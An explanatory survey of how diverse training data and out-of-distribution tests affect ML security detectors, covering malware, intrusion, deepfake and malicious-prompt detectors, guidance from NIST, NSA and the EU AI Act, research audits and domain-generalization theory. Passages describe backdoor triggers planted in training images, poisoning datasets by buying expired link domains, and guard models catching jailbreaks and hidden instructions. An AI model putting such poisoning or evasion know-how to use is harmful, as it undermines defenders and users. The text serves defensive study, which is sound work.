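# Diverse training data and testing beyond training conditions for AI security systems

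## Security models and attacks they have not seen

A security model is a machine-learning model that labels files, network traffic, media, prompts or behaviour as attack or benign. Nobody writes down for it what an attack looks like. Its developers collect examples of attacks and of ordinary activity, and a training procedure finds statistical patterns that separate the two. Part of the appeal is scale: the antivirus firm Kaspersky and the testing institute AV-TEST each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022, according to Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. The weakness is that a new attack may lack the patterns that gave the old ones away. Two common precautions are to train on varied data and to test on data unlike the training data. Most of the evidence about them concerns four kinds of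 model:

- Malware detectors examine a program or document (its header fields, text strings, byte statistics) and judge whether it is malicious.
- Network intrusion detectors examine records of connections, such as the number, size and timing of packets, and pick out traffic that belongs to an attack.
- Deepfake detectors estimate whether a picture, video or voice recording is genuine or the work of a generative model.
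- Malicious-prompt detectors, a type of guard model, read what goes into a language model and flag requests for harmful content, attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and hostile instructions hidden in documents or emails.

### Training, scores and thresholds

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a large public dataset for malware detection, with 3.2 million files in six formats. The files first reached the scanning service VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days later. Software turns each file into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the model until its output is high for the malicious files and low for the benign ones. The training distribution is the mix of attacks, benign activity,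 sources and conditions from which such a dataset is drawn.

The model outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four intrusion detectors on recorded traffic, scored a reserved set of benign connections, and set each model's threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The false-positive rate, which is the share of benign traffic that triggers an alarm, should then be about 1%. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the model flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the balance an operator can accept depends on what follows an alarm. On a content platform, that may be human review, a takedown or a posting ban, so *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as part of the evaluation.

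### What a random split assumes

Evaluators usually shuffle the collected data, train the model on perhaps 70% of it and test on the rest. The test items are new to the model, but they come from the same sources, weeks and attack families (groups of attacks that share code, technique or origin) as the training items. This method assumes that training and test items are independent draws from one distribution, which statisticians call the "i.i.d." assumption. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, regard good performance under that assumption as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that fails this test will probably fail on different kinds of data too, but passing doesn't rule out failure there.

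Detectors can perform much worse on attacks that were left out of their training data. In Zaro's study, four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks under a random split. Zaro also retrained them without one attack family and tested them on that family, repeating this for six families. Average detection was 76% for the best model and 23% for the worst.

A random split can also conceal shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 collections of prompts, several of them entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a detector could do well just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random attack above a random benign item (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same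 collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 on collections left out of training.

Dambra and colleagues note that security models lose their effectiveness outside what their training data covers, and that an attacker who knows this can deliberately pick an attack the data doesn't cover.

### Three kinds of change

Data can depart from the training distribution through concept drift, which is change over time in what attacks and benign activity look like. For example, the final 12 weeks of EMBER2024 contain 75 new malware families, each with ten or more files, that are absent from the previous 52 weeks. Benign activity also changes, and *CAShift* (2025), which studies attack detection in cloud system logs, describes "normality shifts" that can degrade a model even when attackers have done nothing new.

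A model may also move to a new environment, such as another company's network, another app store or another make of camera, where it meets conditions that its training data did not cover, even if the world has not changed. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) ran deepfake detectors on a million smartphone photos. With thresholds calibrated on modern content, even the detector with the fewest false alarms labelled 39% of the real photos fake. The cause is not obvious. For most detectors, heavier processing inside the phone did not raise the false-alarm rate in the way researchers had predicted.

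Security models also face adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack until it works. According to earlier research that *Trident* (2026) cites, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners, read the results and edit the code until nothing flags it. Some services sell help with evading detection. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced the seizure of four domains offering services that included "crypting", the use of software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. A model that has coped with drift and new environments may still fail against an attacker who deliberately searches for its blind spots.

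Statisticians divide the subject differently, and their terms appear throughout the security literature. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift, where certain features become more or less common; label shift, where the proportion of attacks changes; and concept shift, where the relation between features and labels changes. Its example of concept shift is a new malware family that looks identical to benign software in the features the model receives. No threshold can separate the two, because the input lacks the information needed to distinguish them. Security researchers often use "concept drift" for all three kinds of shift, as *ADAPT* (2025) does.

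### Training diversity and volume

Training diversity is the number and balance of distinct groups in the training data, and the term means little unless the writer specifies the groups. They can be attack families, generators of fake images, kinds of benign activity, data sources, the networks or devices that recorded the data, time periods, languages or file formats. A dataset may be diverse in one of these respects but not in another. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. They found no consistent definition of diversity and a tendency to treat size as diversity.

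A larger malware dataset is not always more diverse. EMBER2024 has 1.6 million malicious files in its training and test sets, from 6,787 identified families, but 12 of those families account for 34% of the files and 3,124 have five files or fewer. Dambra and colleagues built a set of 67,000 malicious files, with exactly 100 from each of 670 families. EMBER2024 is more diverse by number of families, but the smaller set is more diverse by how evenly its files are spread across families. Balanced sets are also hard to build. The team went through more than 44 million VirusTotal reports over nearly three months and found only 780 families with at least 100 samples. Only 670 still had 100 after the team discarded files that it could not analyse or that showed no activity when run.

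Adding more training data may help little if the new examples are not varied. In *Phantomware* (2026), researchers retrained a malware detector on altered copies of known malware. Pooling copies from several alteration techniques greatly enlarged the training set, but detection was about the same as with the individual techniques. The researchers attribute this to most of the copies being close to the original samples. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 35 papers from leading venues and found limited or biased training data in 20 of them, including nine with too few examples of some attack patterns.

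Models trained on narrow data learn shortcuts, as *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) argues for recorded network traffic. Adding sources is the natural remedy, but it creates a new shortcut if one source supplies the attacks and another the benign items, because a model can then classify items by their source. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with Android apps in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and an established detection method caught 96% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, the same method caught 85%. In the mixed set, one of the five strongest signs of a benign app was a mention of Google Play's web address.

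In a parallel case from medical imaging, *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on chest X-rays from two scanners. Training on images from one scanner alone lowered AUC considerably, but adding images from the second led to shortcut learning. For security models, likewise, adding a data source is safest when it includes both attacks and benign items.

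### Tests outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ in a stated way from the training data. The statement matters, because, as Ben Braiek and Khomh observe, robustness is hard to assess while the range of changes stays unspecified. Five designs are common:

- A later-period test trains on data up to some date and tests on what came after.
- A held-out-family test removes a whole attack family from training and tests on it.
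- A held-out-dataset or held-out-network test does the same with a data source or a recording environment.
- A perturbation test alters known attacks within set limits and checks whether the model still flags them.
- A live attack trial lets people or programs attack the working system and adapt as they go.

Test designs differ in what is new to the model. A test on data from a later period mixes new attack families with new versions of old ones, while a perturbation test includes no new families. For the purposes of diverse training data and testing beyond training conditions, an attack is novel if it comes from a family, tool or technique absent from training. Individual studies often use a narrower definition.

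### A worked example: one million events a day

Suppose a security model watches a million events a day, 100 of which are attacks. It wrongly flags 1% of benign events. It detects 99% of attacks from families in its training data and 40% of attacks from families it has never seen, which is close to what Zaro measured for XGBoost, a popular type of model. The table compares a day when all 100 attacks come from known families with a day when all 100 come from new ones.

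| | Known families | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 99 | 40 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alarms | 10,098 | 10,039 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | 0.98% | 0.40% |

Even on the good day, about 99 in 100 alarms are false. On the bad day, the model misses 60 attacks, but the total number of alarms falls by only 0.6%, so the people monitoring them have almost no sign that anything is wrong. The problem is also hard to see on days that mix known and new attacks. With 90 known attacks and ten new ones, the model catches about 93 of the 100, which looks good overall even though it misses six of the ten new attacks.

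Precision is low because attacks are rare. Arp and colleagues give the same two rates, 99% detection and 1% false positives, for data with one attack per 100 benign items, where roughly half the alarms are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the original argument with an example of a million log records a day and two intrusions that touched ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be reacting to them. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware-detection tasks need false-positive rates below 0.1%.

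A detection rate is therefore meaningful only alongside its false-positive rate, because a model that flags everything detects every attack. In *REALIS* (2026), a study of AI-image detectors, one detector ranked second on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, even though it flagged 59% of the real images in the hardest test set. Comparing models, or comparing known with unseen attacks, requires holding the false-positive rate fixed and checking that it stays fixed. When Zaro set thresholds on earlier benign traffic and applied them to later traffic, the false-positive rate was 1.4% to 1.6% instead of the intended 1%. In the worked example, a rate of 1.6% would mean 16,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

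AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. If every attack scores above 95% of benign items and below the other 5%, the AUC is 0.95, but a threshold that allows 1% false positives is above every attack's score and catches none. Real results come close to this. In one of Zaro's tests, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.949 on port scans, which were not in its training data, but detected only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), detectors limited to 1% false positives caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos collected from real circulation. AUC is more dependable as a warning, because changing the threshold cannot fix a model that fails to rank attacks above benign items.

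### Two separate claims

The case for the two precautions rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that out-of-distribution (OOD) tests estimate performance on novel attacks more accurately than random splits do. Evidence for this would be OOD test results that match the model's later performance on attacks that nobody had when it was trained. The second is that training on more diverse data, or acting on OOD test results, increases detection of novel attacks at the same false-positive rate.

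Testing a model does not change it, but it can help a team choose a better one. In Zaro's study, XGBoost and a random forest were indistinguishable on known attacks, but the random forest detected 76% of held-out families against 40% for XGBoost, so a team that ran the held-out test would know to prefer the random forest. If the team kept adjusting its models against the same families, the score would overstate how well they detect unseen attacks, a fault that Arp and colleagues call biased parameter selection. A more diverse training set is usually also larger, so an experiment that credits diversity for an improvement has to hold the number of samples constant, or at least show that more samples of the old kind would not have done as well.

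## What official guidance asks for and what published work does

Official texts from American agencies and the European Union include loose versions of both precautions. The texts most directly relevant to security models do not specify how many attack families a developer should train on or what share of new attacks a model must catch.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The EU's AI Act, unlike these two documents, is law. Its rules on data are in the European Commission's *Article 10*, and its rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are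 in *Article 15*.

| Text | Legal force | Variety it names | Testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues | Voluntary | Unforeseen attacks, in testing | Researchers try to break their own defence | None |
| Joint guidance, NSA | Voluntary | Real-world scenarios | Separate evaluation data, then monitoring in use | None |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding on high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting | Test data must meet the same criteria as training data | None |
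| AI Act, Article 15 | As for Article 10 | Faults and attacks, in general terms | No particular test; developers declare their accuracy | An "appropriate" level |

Article 10 does not mention attacks. The other three texts mainly discuss attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tampering with a medical model. Unlike a medical model, a security model is there to stop attacks, and an attacker can get past it by fooling it. Advice on resisting manipulation therefore also applies to detecting attacks, but only to attacks designed to evade a detector.

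### The voluntary guidance

NIST's catalogue is not legally binding. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on the application, and without a recommended tolerance the catalogue cannot set a pass mark.

They are firmer about how to test, arguing that a defence is only as good as its performance against both existing and unforeseen attacks, and that the researchers who propose it should therefore also try to break it. They add that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations tend to be less rigorous than they should be, and new defences often look powerful until somebody tries a different type of attack. Reliable benchmarks are also scarce, and papers use such different assumptions and methods that their results routinely cannot be compared.

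Trying to break a model is a good test of how it handles adaptive attackers. It's less informative about a new malware family whose makers never studied the model, since that family may differ from the training data in ways no tester would think of. Vassilev and colleagues argue that such testing can prevent many kinds of attack and make an attack take more resources than some attackers have, but most defences come without guarantees, so organisations may need other measures too.

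They also want researchers to measure a defence's different qualities together, because improving one may worsen another. For a security model, the obvious pair is detection and false alarms.

In the catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several types of input, such as pictures and sound, does not seem to make a model more resistant to deliberate manipulation when it is trained on unaltered data, although one might expect each type to provide a check on the others. An attacker can succeed by altering one type of input, and researchers have also found efficient ways to alter several together.

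NIST is preparing guidance closer to the subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, covering both the use of AI for security and the security of AI. It was still a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the agency was later reviewing public comments, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*.

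The joint guidance is also voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review the guidance, which deals mainly with data tampering. The agencies follow the six stages of a system's life in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from planning to monitoring in use. They recommend adversarial testing when developers verify a model, and they want the model verified again whenever new data or user feedback enters it.

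The agencies discuss variety under statistical bias, where they say training data should represent "the totality of the information relevant to any given topic". Developers can't meet that standard for malware, because future malware is relevant but doesn't exist yet. The advice on splitting data is more practical. Training, development and evaluation sets should not overlap, and developers should look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. This removes an easy way to inflate a score, since a model may classify a test file correctly only because it is almost identical to one in the training set. But it doesn't produce an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, because two quite different files from one attack family can still fall on opposite sides of the split.

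Concept drift gets more attention. The NSA and its partners say a gradual loss of accuracy is natural, and one of their examples is an antivirus product whose model does not recognise a new type of malware. They recommend covering more real-world scenarios, retraining regularly on current data, and statistically comparing the training data with the data the model now receives. How often to check depends on the application, and high-stakes uses need continuous monitoring.

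They also offer a rule of thumb that slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. This may work for a model that forecasts electricity demand, but it is less reliable for a security model, because a new malware campaign can arrive overnight without anyone having touched the model or its data. A decline in performance may also go unnoticed, because the number of alarms may barely change and measured accuracy won't fall until someone finds and labels the missed attacks.

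Diverse data also carries a security risk. The agencies advise developers to use authoritative sources as far as possible, because outsiders can cheaply corrupt large public collections. Some datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who buys the expired domains behind those links controls what later users download from them. According to the agencies, enough control for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. Developers of security models cannot rely only on authoritative sources, because their malicious examples come from attackers. Each additional source may add attack families that the others lack, but it also gives someone another way to plant misleading examples.

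One suggested remedy is to outnumber the planted examples with clean ones, including slightly altered copies of existing data. The agencies say this can work if the planted examples are few, though altered copies add no new attack families.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The article does not list attack families or time periods. The closest requirement is to identify gaps in the data and say how to address them. A developer could meet it by recording which families and periods the data lack.

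A representative training set for a security model may not be diverse. If a few families dominate real malware, as they do in the EMBER2024 dataset, a representative training set will contain very few examples of each rare family. A set with equal numbers from every family would be more diverse but less representative. Article 10 does not specify whether a malware detector needs representative or diverse data.

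The article also applies the same criteria to training and test data. On a plain reading, a developer could comply by collecting one representative pool of data and splitting it at random. Such a test would measure how the model performs in the current intended setting, but the article does not require a second test on attacks missing from the training data.

Article 15 addresses the problem of new attacks more directly. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". A detector that becomes less accurate as attacks change would have difficulty meeting this requirement. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which include disguised malware. The Act does not define what level is appropriate, but it instructs the Commission to encourage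 the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to state their system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use, but it does not specify the test data. A buyer who saw only the accuracy on a random split would learn little about how the system handles new attacks, as the results of Zaro's intrusion detectors on left-out attack families show. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and note that earlier legal scholarship had given these provisions little attention.

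Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act) and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Those standards are supposed to turn the general duties into technical solutions, so they could still set a pass mark. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

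Many security models may never come under these articles. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the preamble to the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a model that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and malware is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. The two models could use similar methods and even respond to the same attack.

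These examples accompany the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published in May. The product route may be stricter. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the guidance names cybersecurity systems as potentially within that route's scope, and the assessment depends on how much influence a system has over hazardous processes and whether its failure could create or amplify risks.

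### Audits of published research

Official texts set out what authorities consider prudent. To try to find out whether researchers follow that advice, several teams have reviewed published papers and counted the weaknesses they found. These counts can show how common a weakness is, but not how many more attacks a model would have caught without it.

Arp and colleagues, who ran the Google Play experiment on Android malware detection, also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults. Sampling bias, where the data do not adequately represent the real security problem, was at least partly present in 90% of them. Data snooping, where a model learns from information it would not have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults.

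*Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* reviewed 35 papers and found that in 32 of them, researchers reported at least one data problem that had hurt their own model. The most common problem was limited or biased training data, in 20 papers. Ten of those had too few examples of some classes, typically attacks, and eight had too few examples overall to train a good model. Fourteen papers reported concept drift, and six reported inputs altered to fool the model.

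Twenty out of 35 is 57%, well below the 90% that Arp and colleagues found for sampling bias, but the two figures measure different things. Arp and colleagues judged other people's papers against a checklist, while the other team counted explicit admissions of harm. Admissions probably understate the problem, because a researcher who tests only on a random split will not discover that a model fails on later attacks. The 35 papers are also not a random sample, because the team selected them semi-automatically for their relevance to machine learning in security. The figures support the claim that narrow data is a common problem in this field, but not a precise estimate of how common. The same team proposes adding synthetic examples, a remedy that needs its own experiments.

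A larger audit covers the neighbouring field of backdoor defences. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, an attacker might add a small pattern to some training images so that the same pattern later makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Defences look for the doctored images, test whether a model contains a backdoor, or try to remove it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 papers that proposed such defences between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences.

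Most of the tests were narrow. Researchers evaluated over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images that are easy by current standards, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. They typically used one to five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular dates from 2021. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how well the attacks were hidden.

About 58% of the defences took account of an adaptive attacker, with roughly 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. That is hard to reconcile with their own count, which is the better guide and suggests that such tests are common but far from universal. Fewer than half of the papers reported the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, about 48% at AI conferences and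 39% at security conferences. Leaving this out is like quoting a detection rate without a false-positive rate, since a defence can stop every backdoor by ruining the model's accuracy.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks, four model designs and three image collections. On MNIST, two of the defences held the attacks to a success rate of roughly 10% to 18% while the models stayed at least 92% accurate. On ImageNet-1K, only a defence called Metasift worked. It cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less and left the models 66% to 80% accurate, whereas the others either let the backdoor survive or ruined the model. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of intermediate difficulty, Metasift stopped the best-disguised attacks only by driving accuracy below 10%.

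A team choosing a defence would therefore have picked a different one depending on which collection it used. This is good evidence that a narrow test can mislead, at least for backdoor defences. It is weaker evidence that a broad test predicts performance on new attacks, because all five attacks in the experiments were already public.

The difficulty of a test did not reliably predict how well a defence would perform either. BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, succeeded 93.8% of the time in one set of tests against a defence that clusters training data to find doctored items. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence that survives the worst case does not always handle easier ones, though researchers often assume it will. They recommend testing on simple and complex datasets, different families of models, and both established and recent attacks, and they consider this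 variety more important than the number of tests.

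## What theory says about diverse data and new attacks

Both precautions assume that a model can learn something from old attacks that still holds for new ones. Sommer and Paxson (2010) questioned this in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper about why so few organisations used machine learning to find intrusions in their networks despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is good at finding things similar to its training examples, as in product recommendation and spam filtering, whereas intrusion detection required finding activity unlike anything in the training data. Many researchers trained models on normal traffic alone and treated every departure from it as a possible attack. That works only in a closed world, where the training data cover everything normal. Real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless traffic, which set off false alarms that analysts must spend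 time checking.

### Replies to the closed-world argument

Sommer and Paxson themselves offered one reply, which is to train the model on attacks as well as normal traffic and expect it to find variations of known attacks. The models in Zaro's study and in most of the malware research are trained this way. How well they detect new attacks depends on how closely those attacks resemble old ones. Zaro's detectors caught some attacks from families left out of training but missed many others, so new attacks sometimes resemble old ones closely enough to be detected, but not reliably.

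An experiment by Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021), in *MOTIF*, gives some support to both sides. They assembled 3,095 Windows malware files from 454 families, using published reports in which human analysts had identified the family. They withheld the 131 files that were the only member of their family, along with 297 files from other families, and trained three outlier detectors on the rest. They then tested whether the detectors would flag the 131 as unfamiliar. One detector flagged none of them. The best flagged 38%, but only 23% of all the files it flagged came from new families. Picking withheld files at random would have been more precise, since 31% of them came from new families.

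This result suggests that new malware families look much like old ones in the features the model receives. That would make them hard to detect as new, but it may make it somewhat easier for a classifier to recognise them as malware. The experiment doesn't show whether the new families also look like ordinary software, because the collection contains no benign files.

Another reply is to treat each whole family as a single example. A model trained on one family may learn only that family's quirks, but a model trained on 100 families might learn what they have in common, and a new family would then be one more example of the same kind. Theorists call each family, network, source or period a domain, meaning a distribution of inputs together with the correct labels, and have studied when learning carries over from some domains to others.

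### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model trained in a source domain and used in a target domain. Leaving aside a term for the limited size of the samples, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + distance + best joint error.

Take a malware detector trained on last year's files and used on this year's:

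- **Source error** is the share of last year's files that the model gets wrong. A random split estimates it.
- **Distance** depends on the kinds of model that the training procedure could have produced. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on last year's files with how often they disagree on this year's. The distance is the largest such difference over all pairs. If attackers start writing malware in a new programming language, two models that agreed on nearly all the old files may disagree on many new ones, because nothing in the old data forced a choice between them.
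- **Best joint error** comes from the single model that does best on both years together. It is that model's error on last year's files plus its error on this year's. This term is large under concept shift, as when a new family looks identical to benign software in the features.

The proof compares the trained model with a reference model, the one that does best on both years. The trained model's error on this year's files is at most the reference model's error on those files plus the rate at which the two models disagree on them. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on last year's files plus the distance. On last year's files, the two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

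Suppose the source error is 1%, the most divergent pair of models gives different outputs on 2% of last year's files and 30% of this year's, and the best joint error is 2%. The target error is then at most 1 + 28 + 2 = 31%. Testing on a random split of last year's files would have measured only the 1% source error.

A team can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell new files from old. If that classifier does little better than chance, the two sets are close. But the team needs the new files first, so this method can detect a change only after it has begun. Estimating the best joint error requires labels for the new files as well.

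The bound has two practical weaknesses. First, it concerns total error, which means little when attacks are rare. With 100 attacks among a million events, a model that flags nothing has an error of 0.01%. The bound is informative about missed attacks only if the target domain contains attacks and benign items in comparable numbers. Second, the bound is loose. When Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on sentiment classification, the distance alone was well above one half, the error from tossing a coin. However, the bound had much the same shape as the real error curve, and more distant sources led to higher error, so it is better for comparing training sets than for predicting a detection rate.

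The bound bears on the debate about diversity and volume because adding files from the same source shrinks the sampling term but does not change the distance. Ben-David and colleagues note that data from a biased source cannot reduce error beyond a certain point, however much of it there is.

Adding different sources can reduce the distance. Their extension to several sources uses the distance between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources, and a mixture may be closer than any single source. For example, a company whose traffic is part office work and part web hosting may not resemble either an office network or a hosting provider, but a mixture of the two could come close. This helps only if one model can do well on both the mixture and the target. A source in which the same features correspond to different labels makes that harder, so extra diversity can also raise the bound.

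### How many domains are enough

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, asked what happens as the number of training domains grows. They assume that the training domains and the new domain are drawn at random from the same fixed pool, and that examples are then drawn from each domain. Under these conditions, they bound the gap between a model's average error on the training domains and its expected error on a new one.

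The limit has two main parts. One shrinks as each domain supplies more examples. The other shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of domains, and extra examples per domain don't reduce it. Going from 10 domains to 40 halves this second part, and halving it again takes 160, so early domains reduce it far more than later ones. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so real error may fall faster.

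The method also adjusts the classifier using an unlabelled sample from the new domain. This suits a detector moved to a new company's network, where a day of traffic supplies the sample, but it suits a new malware family less well because the first few files arrive mixed with unrelated files.

The guarantee covers average error across randomly drawn new domains, as *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) also points out. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, explain that this may not be enough, because an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of domains and only errors in the rest. Security models show this kind of unevenness. For example, Zaro's XGBoost detector did far worse on port scans than its average for unseen families.

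Dwork and colleagues therefore require acceptable error in nearly every domain, and they calculate how many randomly drawn domains that takes. They assume that at least one available model performs acceptably in every domain. The number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the available models can "shatter". The models shatter a set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some model does well on one group and badly on the other.

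If all the domains are similar enough, the dimension is 1. If they fall into clusters, the dimension is at most the number of clusters. Fifty ransomware families built from the same leaked code may therefore add little more than one of them would, even though a dataset's description would list 50.

### Learning only what stays the same

A developer with several domains could also use them to identify shortcuts, such as the mention of Google Play's web address in the Android experiment by Arp and colleagues. With data from many app stores, that clue would work in some and fail in others, while malicious behaviour would indicate malware in all of them. Invariant risk minimization, a training method proposed in 2019, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment.

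Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed when invariant risk minimization succeeds in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their mathematical model, each item has some features whose relation to the label never changes and others whose relation varies by environment. They assume unlimited examples from each environment, so any failure is due to having too few environments.

When the observed data are a linear function of the features, the method finds the right classifier if the environments outnumber the dimensions of the changeable features. Otherwise it relies partly on changeable features, and the resulting classifier scores better on the training environments than the right one does. With 20 independent shortcuts, for example, data from 21 sources would be enough. Data from 15 sources would leave six combinations of shortcuts that look stable, and adding more files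 from those 15 sources would not expose them.

The non-linear case, which is closer to modern neural networks, has no such threshold for the number of sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that is almost identical to the right one on the training environments but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far from them. The classifier's accuracy can fall almost to zero where a shortcut's relation to the label reverses. Training environments that roughly cover the space of possibilities would prevent this, but then ordinary training on the pooled data should do about as well.

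Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the practical version of the method can miss natural regularities even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. These results are a reason to collect varied data before looking for a clever way to train on it.

### When the future differs from the past

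The results on the number of domains all assume that future domains are drawn in the same way as past ones. Both Blanchard et al. and Dwork et al. state this assumption explicitly. The bound for a single target domain doesn't require a random draw, but it gives only a weak guarantee unless the target is close to the sources. Invariant learning has a similar requirement in the non-linear case.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, replaced the random draw with an opponent who chooses each new test distribution. If the opponent can only mix the existing domains in new proportions, the worst mixture for any model is the single domain on which it does worst. Attackers who only change how often they use known attack families therefore cannot push a security model's average error above its error on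 the worst family. Reporting the error for each family is enough to show that limit.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the opponent go somewhat beyond mixtures of existing domains. Computing a model that does well then becomes exponentially harder, and without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee better results than ordinary training or a noisy variant of it. Even this opponent has to build each distribution by reweighting existing domains, but an attacker who invents a new technique is not limited in this way. They note that good performance on an arbitrary new distribution is impossible in general.

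### Estimating how much malware is still unseen

If items are drawn at random, the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next one belongs to a group not yet seen. It equals the number of groups seen exactly once, divided by the total number of items. When any one file is removed from a collection, its family is missing from the rest only if that file was the family's sole member. The share of such files therefore estimates how likely the next file is to come from a new family.

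In the MOTIF collection of 3,095 malware files, 131 of the 454 families (29%) have a single file. If sampling were random, an estimated 131 / 3,095, or about 4.2%, of new malware files would come from unseen families, which is around 42 of the next 1,000.

Even if only 4% of attacks came from new families, a model with the detection rates in the worked example of a million events a day would miss about 3.5% of all attacks, and nearly three quarters of those misses would come from the new families.

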